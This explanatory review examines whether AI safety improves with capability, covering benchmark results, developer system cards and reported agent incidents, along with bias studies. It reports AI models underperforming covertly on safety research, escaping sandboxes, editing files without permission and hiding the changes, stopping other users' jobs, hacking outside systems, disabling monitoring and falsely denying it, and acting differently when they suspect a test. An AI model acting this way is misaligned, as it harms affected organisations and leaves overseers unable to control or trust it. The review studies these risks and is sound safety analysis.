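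The reversal didn't extend to flattery. When users demanded praise and the models had no special instructions, the two versions of Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 3.19 and 3.29, compared with 2.64 for Flash. A single average score for sycophancy can therefore hide opposite effects of model size.

A short instruction had a larger effect than size. Telling the models to put truth before agreement lowered the average sycophancy score from 2.21 to 1.16, a drop more than four times the gap between Pro and Flash in the 2.5 generation. The behaviour may therefore be easy to correct. Because every prompt was designed to elicit sycophancy, though, the audit can't show whether the same instruction would make a model contradict users who are right.

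The grades are also unreliable. The grader was one of the models under test, and its severity scores correlated at only 0.23 with those of a human panel of Keough, three family members and one other person. The tiny gap between Pro and Flash in the 3.0 generation deserves little weight. The difference between generations is more convincing. Without instructions, the 2.5 models averaged 2.64 and the 3.0 models averaged 2.01.

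### Robot plans that work but are unsafe

Awareness of physical danger barely improves with size in open models. In one task from *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Putting it on the table achieves the goal but leaves it within the child's reach, so a safe plan puts it in a drawer. The model is told where the child is, but not which actions are dangerous.

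One study tested 18 open models, with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 1,044 difficult tasks. With each tenfold increase in size, feasibility, the share of plans that would achieve the goal, rose by 26.8 percentage points. The share of plans that were both feasible and safe rose by 12.0 points, or 0.45 times as much as feasibility. Safety awareness, the share of plans that avoided the danger whether or not they would work, rose by only 4.5 points, or 0.17 times as much as feasibility.

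Better planning alone could produce a ratio of about 0.45, because open models of all sizes avoided the danger in roughly half their plans.

If the trend for safety awareness held, an open model would need about 200,000 trillion parameters to match the best proprietary one, an absurd size roughly 300,000 times that of the largest model in the test. Three proprietary models already scored 71–81%, with GPT-5 the highest. But proprietary training wasn't enough by itself, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 scored 50.3% and 54.5%. Reasoning before answering wasn't enough either. It raised the feasibility of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp from about 52% to 99.3%, but its safety awareness only from 46.4% to 56.7%.

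The researchers suggest that the training method is decisive, though companies publish too little about their training to show which part of it matters. The companies also don't publish the sizes of these proprietary models, so size could still contribute. But size alone seems unlikely to explain the results, because models that all plan almost perfectly differ widely in how often they avoid danger.

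### Staying within permissions

An agent can also complete a task by using more power than it needs. To move one file, for example, it might choose a tool that can reorganise the whole disk. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten frontier models for this behaviour in email, online shopping and file management. The researchers sorted the options into five levels of privilege, which the models couldn't see, and made sure that broader options would often work too.

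In 600 requests, the models had to choose a skill, a written package of instructions for a type of task. In another 1,543, they received a skill and had to choose tools that stayed within its limits. The models failed on 35.5–52.7% of the skill choices and 45.2–66.6% of the tool choices. When a broader tool was more convenient, every model failed at least 75% of the time.

Larger models did better in some families and worse in others. Claude Opus 4.7 failed less often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both skills (35.5% vs. 40.3%) and tools (47.4% vs. 56.8%). Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on fewer tool choices overall than Gemini 3 Flash, but it failed on 22.5% of the most straightforward requests, compared with 4.5% for Flash. GPT-5.4 failed more often than GPT-5.4-mini on all eight types of request.

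GPT-5.4's failure rate in the tool test overstates how often it overreached, because Li and colleagues also count an empty or unreadable answer as a failure. GPT-5.4 gave such answers 22.8% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the mini version, but it chose excessive tools less often, at 43.8% against 58.8%. The larger model was worse at choosing skills but overreached less when choosing tools.

Li and colleagues conclude that models don't become more restrained as they grow, but their data support the slightly weaker claim that larger models aren't reliably more restrained. They also never told the models to choose the least powerful skill, and they graded the choices without carrying them out, so many of the failures might have been harmless in practice. Still, in the second test they gave the models the full text of the skill's limits, and no model consistently treated them as binding.

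### Better on one test and worse on another

OpenAI has reported a much larger improvement in a related property. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the public product, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so 0% of the time. This is only one test, run by the models' developer, but a drop that large is unlikely to be noise. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

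But the same model, GPT-6 Astra, did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on another property. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did poorer work on safety research without telling the user. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as capabilities research and about 10% when it was described as safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol had almost no such gap.

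The drop in performance was associated with ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. The main failure was therefore dishonesty. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful outputs, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. Someone comparing the two models could call Astra much safer or less trustworthy, depending on which of these tests they looked at.

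The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was less safe by OpenAI's own standards. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped the model's planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it had fallen short in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks, which is close to the property GPT-6 Astra had just done so well on. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

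If developers withhold models that do badly on safety tests, safety appears to improve more smoothly across released models than it does across all the models they train. Comparisons between released models then overstate how reliably safety improves with capability.

Some failures can't appear in a small model because it stops working before it reaches them, so an exponent fitted to smaller models can't predict them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for a long time. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and during limited internal use it failed in ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and improved the model's alignment and monitoring before restoring limited access.

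### Changing the training method

The most direct way to separate the effects of size and training is to vary both. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) did this in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, starting from versions without their built-in safety guardrails. Their baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same request. DPO makes the safe answer more likely relative to the unsafe one and uses a fixed copy of the starting model to limit how far the new model drifts from it.

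With standard DPO, larger models gave more harmful answers to requests unlike those in their training data. The researchers then tried a method that presents the pairs from easy to hard. The untrained model first writes its own answer to each request, and a score measures how close that answer is to each of the two in the pair:

score = similarity to the safe answer − similarity to the unsafe answer

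Similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 give a score of 0.3, and the pair is relatively easy because the model already leans towards the safe answer. Reversing the two similarities gives a score of −0.3, and the pair is hard. The method divides the pairs into three groups by difficulty and trains on the easiest group first, gradually adding harder pairs within each group. The model trained on each group becomes the reference for the next.

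Compared with standard DPO, the staged method reduced the rate of harmful answers by 1.6 percentage points in the smallest model, 13 in the middle one and 29 in the largest, where the average across three benchmarks fell from about 33% to 4%. The staged method kept the rate between 2% and 8% at every size. Testing only standard DPO would have made safety training seem less effective as models grow, largely because of a problem with that method.

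Kumar and colleagues trained each size only once for this comparison and tested nothing above 8 billion parameters. In the main experiment, which they ran three times, the staged method's advantage was 24.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but only about 8 points for Llama and Yi models of similar size. When they started from ordinary releases with guardrails intact, standard DPO already left few harmful answers, so there was little for the staged method to improve. The size trend may therefore be specific to Qwen3 models without guardrails, but it shows that how safety changes with size can depend on the training method.

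Older experiments show the same dependence in a more extreme form. Canale reanalysed public data on classifiers, models that sort text into categories, with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The researchers who trained these models had attacked them with altered text and then trained them on the attacks. Canale estimated how much compute each model needed to bring the attackers' success rate down to 10%. When training used a strong attack, all 16 runs on a spam-detection task reached that target, and the compute needed grew as N^0.60. When training used a weaker attack, no model reached it.

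The final test also used the strong attack, which gave the models trained on it an advantage. Even so, using a larger model did not make up for the weaker training method, while changing the training attack brought even the smallest model to the target. A scaling exponent reflects the training method as much as the risk, and the choice of method often matters more than model size.

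## Why a better-behaved model can carry more risk

Expected harm can rise even while a model misbehaves less often. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

expected harm = rate of bad actions × number of occasions × average damage per bad action

Suppose a model does something harmful on one task in 1,000. People give it a million tasks a year, and each of the 1,000 harmful acts costs $100 to put right, for a total of $100,000. Its successor misbehaves a tenth as often, so people give it five times as many tasks, including more important work, and each harmful act now costs $1,000. The new model commits only 500 harmful acts a year, but they cost $500,000. Expected harm has risen fivefold (0.1 × 5 × 10 = 5), although the model is ten times better behaved. The rate of harmful acts would have had to fall fiftyfold to keep the damage at $100,000.

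People have reason to use a more reliable model more and check it less, so a fall in the first of the three factors tends to raise the other two. The average damage is also hard to estimate, because it may come almost entirely from rare disasters. If one harmful act in 10,000 cost $10 million and the rest cost nothing, the average would be $1,000, but someone who examined a few hundred of these acts would probably see no damage.

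### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic described a case of this in April 2026, when it gave a limited group of customers access to Claude Mythos Preview. In the system card, its report on the model's tests, Anthropic called the model the "best-aligned model that we have released to date" by a significant margin, but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released.

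Anthropic explained this by comparing models to mountain guides. A seasoned guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in greater danger, because people hire seasoned guides for harder climbs in more remote places. Similarly, a more capable model can do more damage when it acts on a bad intention or misunderstands a request. Users also tend to give it more powerful tools and supervise it less. It often solves problems in ways an average user wouldn't think of, which makes casual supervision less effective.

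Most of the measured rates improved. Mythos Preview showed less than half as much deception-related behaviour as its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and misuse attempts succeeded less than half as often. When Anthropic staff used the model, automated monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of its responses.

The failures that remained were more serious. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model got onto the open internet and sent the researcher an unexpected email. It then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. In another case, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped similar jobs belonging to every other user, despite warnings to be careful. In a third, it edited files it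 had no permission to edit and kept the changes out of the file history.

Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions of the model. Those versions were already less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6, so the incidents are fairly direct evidence that a model can take unwanted actions less often and still cause worse incidents. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal.

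The claim that total risk rose is harder to check because Anthropic didn't quantify the increase in use or damage. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published alongside the system card, breaks the risk down further. Anthropic separately assessed whether the model would attempt a harmful action and whether the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security. It judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". This assessment covers only harm that the model causes on its own initiative, not honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people.

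Some results also suggest that the model is not better behaved in every respect. When testers started it partway through a task in which it had apparently already sabotaged its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage. In a business simulation run by the company Andon Labs, early versions of the model competed more aggressively than Opus 4.6 when told to pursue only a given goal.

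Researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit, expect capability to raise the first factor as well. In *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, they agree that stronger models will be used more, have more powerful tools and have a greater chance of causing serious harm. But they add that models that can do more reasoning out of sight are more likely to start deceiving their developers strategically, without anyone noticing or training it out. Anthropic found no sign of this in Mythos Preview. If it did happen, the measured rate of bad actions might stay low while the true rate rose.

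### How rare failures escape testing

Before letting Mythos Preview work as an agent inside the company, Anthropic restricted it to a small group of testers for 24 hours. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in ordinary internal use.

One reason is that rarer failures take more testing to find. If a failure happens with probability p in each session, the chance of seeing none in n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, testers need roughly 3/p sessions. That is about 3,000 sessions for a failure that occurs once in 1,000, and about 3 million for one that occurs once in a million. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups by early versions in fewer than one in a million transcripts of coding sessions, which is too rare for a day of testing to catch reliably.

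Anthropic also had trouble imitating the very long sessions on networked computers in which the worst incidents happened. Running more short tests wouldn't have solved that. As models improve, testers need more sessions and more realistic ones to detect the remaining failures.

### Rates in later Claude models

In one test, the same type of failure later became much more common, and then much less common. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported how often three models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5, released in June 2026, did so in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 in September and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 in November.

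These three results show one large drop followed by a difference too small to mean much, rather than a steady trend, even though capability kept rising. The drop came after a summer of embarrassing incidents, so Anthropic may well have found the problem and trained it away. From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, the rate fell by a factor of about 12.6, so use and damage together would have had to grow by more than that for expected harm from this behaviour to rise.

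Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that Opus 5.5, without the extra safeguards used in the public product, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested as agents. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work, so the drop in refusals may partly result from reducing needless ones.

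The summer's incidents show how much a model's rate of misbehaviour depends on the situation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had turned off the usual cybersecurity safeguards and deliberately left the model connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations.

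In separate tests built by an outside partner, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems on four occasions. The partner's set-up had mistakenly connected the models to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. That is about one case per 120 million transcripts, but in most of them the model had little opportunity to break into anything. A rate of 21% in one hacking test and a rate close to zero across everything else can both be correct, but a customer can't tell from either alone what to expect when an agent has internet access and a difficult task.

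Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents partly to weaknesses in the company's operational security. It also identifies motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as problems in the models.

Anthropic's overall estimate of the risk from its models rose slightly over the year. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions very low, though not fully negligible, for the models deployed by summer 2025. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 called its alignment risk very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. By September, Anthropic had raised its assessment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. It kept that rating for Mythos 5.2, and the independent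 commentator Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The rating therefore got worse partly because Anthropic learned more about its existing models, rather than because a new model behaved worse.

### When a model suspects a test

A low rate in testing is reassuring only if the model behaves similarly when it isn't being tested. If it recognises tests and acts more carefully in them, the measured rate will be too low. The rate that testers see is an average:

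measured rate = a × rate when suspicious + (1 − a) × rate when not suspicious

Here a is the share of tests in which the model suspects that it is being tested. Suppose the model misbehaves in 2% of all tests, but never when it is suspicious. If a is 40%, it misbehaves in 2%/0.6, or about 3.3%, of the tests it doesn't suspect. If a is 90%, it misbehaves in 2%/0.1, or 20%, of them. A model that often suspects it is being tested could therefore behave much worse in real use than its test result suggests.

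In April, Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs that it privately considered that it might be being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Anthropic thought this was low enough for the results to remain useful, particularly alongside other evidence. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored high for awareness of being tested, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These four figures come from a method similar to the one behind the 29% figure, but the scoring differs, so they are comparable only with each other. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in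 an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model can notice a test without changing what it does. A high score in Anthropic's audit is supposed to mean that this awareness influenced a concrete choice, but cheema finds the wording confusing and criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. Awareness could even make behavior worse, because a model that thinks nothing around it is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid. This could partly explain the four incidents in which the model's instructions described a simulation.

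In one version of its behavioural audit of an early Mythos Preview, Anthropic altered the model's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested. Comparing the model's rate of bad actions with and without this change gives an estimate of how much that awareness affects its behaviour, although the change may have other effects too. If the two rates were close, the audit's results could be trustworthy even if the model noticed every test.

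### Low risk because of limited capabilities

In October 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case for low risk. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

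If models cause little catastrophic harm because they aren't yet capable of it, further progress removes that protection, and better alignment or security would have to replace it. This is almost the opposite of the claim that capability makes AI safer.

Anthropic's argument also depends partly on this kind of limit. The first of the eight claims in its *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the skills needed to misbehave without detection. Other claims concern the expected harm from known problems and the chance that severe problems remain undiscovered. The report's stated limitations include that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

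Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

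Nobody knows how much longer limited capabilities will keep the risk low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate assessment with much more access, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from July's models was low. But it thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. In September, before finishing that assessment, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

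Redwood Research's rough guess is that if AI made AI research three times as fast and developers took no special precautions against hidden misalignment, the risk would be about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI taking over. At ten times the speed, the equivalent would be 5%, which is 20 times as high, and at full automation it would be 25%. Mowshowitz gives METR's estimate of the current speed-up inside Anthropic as about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three. METR and Redwood may not measure speed in exactly the same way, and Redwood stresses that its numbers are very uncertain. The numbers are mainly useful for illustrating how risk could grow much faster than capability when several factors increase together.

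### OpenAI's agent incidents

Incidents outside planned experiments can reveal damage that tests miss. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

One of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July, OpenAI was testing another agent when it hacked Hugging Face. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that the hack surprised officials and that OpenAI responded by slowing its model development and overhauling its research and training systems.

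Nineteen cases can't establish a failure rate without knowing how many tasks the agents performed and what share of their failures OpenAI found and published. The concentration in May and June could reflect a worse model, a change in how people used it, or a more thorough search of those months. The cases do show that failures reached organisations that hadn't agreed to take part in a test. They also show that a failure can lead to months of undetected exposure, or slow the developer's own work, even when the direct damage is small.

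*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reported that in two later cases, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Such a failure adds more expected harm than a single bad action because it also makes later bad actions more likely to succeed.

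### Whether better models also improve the defences

Optimists can accept this arithmetic and reply that capable models also strengthen security, monitoring and oversight. Anthropic made this argument for Mythos Preview, saying that the model's potential, above all in defending computer systems, justified risks that seemed manageable. In the illustrative example, stronger safeguards would exactly cancel the fivefold rise in expected harm if they cut the share of harmful attempts that get through from half to a tenth.

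There is good evidence that strong models help defenders find weaknesses. Pogorelec reported a test on 1,829 publicly known software flaws. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, while Opus 5.5, running without its safeguards, rediscovered 81.3%. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said successive Claude models had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find" in the Firefox browser. But he also said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery results, which means many bugs had survived the earlier rounds. An attacker with an equally strong model could have found them too. The benefit depends on defenders getting the model first and fixing what it finds, which is part of the case for restricting who may use Mythos.

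Ordinary security also limits what a misaligned model can do. Mythos Preview escaped from one sandbox, but it found no new way out of another that testers had configured properly and kept up to date. A model that helps engineers fix their systems may therefore make its successors easier to contain.

The evidence on monitoring is more mixed. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, an initial scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to review that many. That is a gain in oversight, and the search found all four known incidents again. However, an earlier AI-run search had missed a set of transcripts containing one of them, and Anthropic noticed this only while gathering material for METR. OpenAI's monitors also mostly missed its model's covert underperformance on safety research.

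The best test of the optimists' reply would be to improve the agent and its monitor together and measure whether the share of harmful attempts that get past the monitor rises or falls. Anthropic has published a small part of this comparison. An early version of Mythos Preview was noticeably better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without a monitor flagging them. Anthropic judged the final version only somewhat stronger at evading safeguards and saw no dramatic increase in risk.

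## Whether more capable models serve social groups and languages equally

A model can stay within its permissions, finish every task and still serve some people worse than others. It might suggest lower-status jobs to applicants with certain names, or give worse answers in Swahili than in English. Greater capability could plausibly help with both problems, because a more capable model should be better at following instructions to avoid stereotypes, and training on more text exposes a model to more of the world's smaller languages. So far, the evidence of improvement is stronger for languages than for stereotypes.

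### Passing a bias test by declining to answer

BBQ offers three answers to each question: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it, and "unknown". "Unknown" is the correct answer to the ambiguous questions, so a model that always chooses it gets a perfect score on them, regardless of whom it would pick if "unknown" were not an option.

The usual bias score for ambiguous questions is:

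bias score = 100 × (1 − u) × (2s − 1)

Here u is the share of questions that the model answers with "unknown", and s is the share of its other answers that fit the stereotype. The score runs from −100 to 100, and 0 is neutral. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 20 of 100 questions, and 48 of its other 80 answers fit the stereotype. Its score is 100 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 16. After further training it answers "unknown" to 90 questions, and 8 of the other 10 answers fit the stereotype. Its score is now 100 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 6. The model gives 8 stereotyped answers instead of 48, which is a benefit. But when it picks someone, it follows the stereotype 80% of the time, up from 60%.

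In *Bias Similarity Measurement*, Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026) ran more than a million prompts on 30 models and compared base models with their tuned chat versions. Tuning lowered the bias score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 18.6 to 1.4, but raised that of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from 12.0 to 15.7, because it replaced more of the answers that went against stereotypes than of those that fitted them. By this score alone, bias has almost disappeared in the newest proprietary model in the study, GPT-5 mini, which scored 0.2, compared with 72.4 for the much older GPT-2.

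Jeong and colleagues also used UnQover, a test that offers two answers and no "unknown" option. Stereotyped preferences reappeared, especially in the smaller models. GPT-4o mini, which often declined to answer on BBQ, leaned towards the female option on UnQover.

They then compared the models' internal activity before and after tuning, using a similarity score on which 1 means the two patterns are essentially the same. The average score was above 0.94 for all five pairs of models they list. They conclude that tuning suppresses stereotypes without removing them. The score is weak evidence for this, because it covers all of a model's activity on these prompts and could stay high even if a small change had removed a stereotype. The answers in UnQover are better evidence, since they show the preference directly.

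### Word associations and forced choices

GPT-4 correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of ambiguous BBQ questions. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) then tried methods that psychologists use on people who sincerely support equality but still make stereotyped associations. In their word test, a model assigns each word in a list to one of two group labels. In one example, GPT-4 assigned all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black".

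That example probably overstates racial bias, because English uses black and white as metaphors for bad and good in contexts unrelated to race. The association was weaker when the test used African names. But across eight models, stereotyped associations appeared on 19 of 21 topics, including gender and science, which colour metaphors can't explain.

Bai and colleagues also asked models to make decisions. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommended which should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial job. It was more likely to recommend the White candidate for the executive job. Larger models tended to make stronger word associations, but bias in decisions seemed unrelated to size. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier.

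The format of a question can matter as much as its content. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, adapted existing benchmarks to present the same question in two formats. A model might be told that a school needs a maths teacher and answer yes or no for Mary, and separately for James, or it might have to choose between them. They measured the parity gap, the share of answers favouring one side minus the share favouring the other, which is 0 when a model favours both equally.

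On most of the tests, gaps barely exceeded 0.1 when the models considered one person or group at a time. When the models had to choose between two, the gender gap on StereoSet, a test of stereotyped sentences, was 0.51 to 0.65 in all ten main models. A gap of 0.6 means choosing one side 80% of the time. Offering "prefer not to answer" did little to reduce the gap on that test, because the models chose it at most 20% of the time and their other answers were just as lopsided. When a passage gave enough information to answer the question, results were similar whether the models considered one at a time or chose between two.

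Larger models had larger gaps on forced-choice bias tests. Across 12 models, the correlation between model size and gap size was between 0.69 and 0.84 on StereoSet and on a test where models choose who gets an advantage such as a job. On BBQ it was weaker and not statistically significant. Marcuzzi and colleagues describe this as scaling making bias worse, but in the test about advantages the models mostly favoured women, so a larger gap meant favouring women more strongly. The researchers also asked every question twice with the options swapped, so a weak model that always picks option A gets a perfect parity gap of 0. Some of the small models may therefore look fair because they weren't responding to the question.

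The same caution applies to step-by-step reasoning. Without it, the gap for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on another stereotype test fell from 0.77 to 0, which could mean the model was less prejudiced or paid less attention to the two people. Still, reasoning clearly didn't remove the models' preference. An employer who uses a model to screen applicants should therefore have it assess them one at a time, with enough information to justify a decision.

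Fairness also doesn't improve steadily with model size in tests closer to real uses. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) combined 12 tests of uses such as medical advice, recruitment and translation into a fairness score out of 100, giving the most harmful kinds of mistake triple weight. GPT-4.1 scored 47.6, while the smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored 57.9. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters scored 43.3, 44.2 and 41.6. The five larger or commercial models all beat these three Llamas, so capability may help up to a point. But a single overall score hides a lot of variation between tests. Much of GPT-4.1's deficit came from one mental health test, on which it scored 0.10 out of 1 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.57.

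### Biases that models form from experience

Removing every stereotype from the training data wouldn't guarantee equal treatment, because an agent can form new ones as it works. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, gave models a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. The player tries to make as many successful hires as possible while filling 40 jobs in an imaginary city with applicants from four invented groups. After each hire, the player learns whether that applicant succeeded. The player doesn't know that every applicant has the same 90% chance of success in every job.

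The jobs fall into four classes, such as doctors and lawyers at the top and janitors at the bottom. Wu and colleagues measured how unevenly each group was spread across them:

stratification = 2 − average entropy of the groups' job distributions

Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of a group's hires in each class. Stratification is 0 when each group is spread evenly over the four classes (an entropy of 2), 1 when each is split evenly between two classes, and 2 when each works in only one. Random hiring gives about 0.25 because each group gets only around ten jobs, which rarely divide evenly.

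Human players averaged 0.84 on the stratification index, and the frontier models of 2025 averaged 1.39. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, reached 1.83. Newer and larger models stratified more in every family the researchers compared, and Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku. Which group got which jobs varied a lot from one run to the next, so the models were mostly sticking with whatever had worked early on rather than repeating associations with the invented names.

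In a sense the models were playing well, because nothing in the goal rewards trying a different group when 90% of hires succeed. When Wu and colleagues lowered the success rate to 10%, giving the models more reason to explore, stratification fell, though not reliably in every model. Adding diversity to the stated goal worked best. The problem was much more that the models competently pursued an incomplete goal than that they lacked knowledge, and omissions from a narrow goal matter more as models get better at pursuing it. Real employers also rarely face groups with identical chances in every job, so the game demonstrates the mechanism better than it predicts the size of the effect in practice.

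### Prejudice against dialects

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared how models described the writers of texts in African American English and in Standard American English. The models' descriptions were fairly positive when researchers asked explicitly about African Americans, but when only the dialect hinted at race, the associations were more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded in experiments. Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* lists models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 among those tested.

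The University of Chicago's *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* reports that training with human feedback reduced open racism but not dialect prejudice. This is one of the clearest cases of safety training improving the behaviour testers look for without changing a related one. Larger models were no better than smaller ones.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) found the problem in somewhat newer models. Three models, including DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4, rated 2,019 tweets in African American English and their Standard American English equivalents from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and aggression. They rated the African American English versions as less intelligent and more aggressive. The differences generally grew when a model saw both versions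 together, much as Marcuzzi and colleagues found for other groups. They also grew when the prompt named the dialect, the opposite of what Hofmann's results would suggest.

Kondapally and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This reduced dialect bias on several traits when the model rated tweets separately, but the improvement didn't hold consistently when it saw them side by side.

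Training data is part of the cause. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) cite research that found African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets, partly because automatic quality and toxicity filters remove it. They also cite evidence that reward models, which score answers during training, tend to give higher scores to text in other varieties of English. A larger model trained on the same filtered text would inherit both problems.

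### Advice for people with few options

The same advice can help one person and endanger another, so equal treatment isn't always enough. *HEARSAYBENCH* contains 400 requests for help based on conditions described in United Nations and human rights reports. The person asking only hints at the main obstacle, such as being stateless or unable to leave an employer, so the model has to infer it. People from 37 countries checked a sample of 200 requests and recognised the intended situation in 94.5% of them.

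A language model then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on several scales. One scale measured how well the answer showed an understanding of the situation. Another measured whether the person could follow the advice. The benchmark calls this "capability", but it doesn't measure a model's general capability. Two separate scores covered the risk of physical harm and the risk of punishment by family, employers or the community, with higher scores for safer advice.

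| Older or smaller model → newer or larger one | Understanding | Safety of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 → Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.87 → 4.15 | 2.95 → 2.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.07 → 4.18 | 2.80 → 2.91 |
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-6.1-sol | 3.72 → 4.41 | 2.59 → 3.08 |

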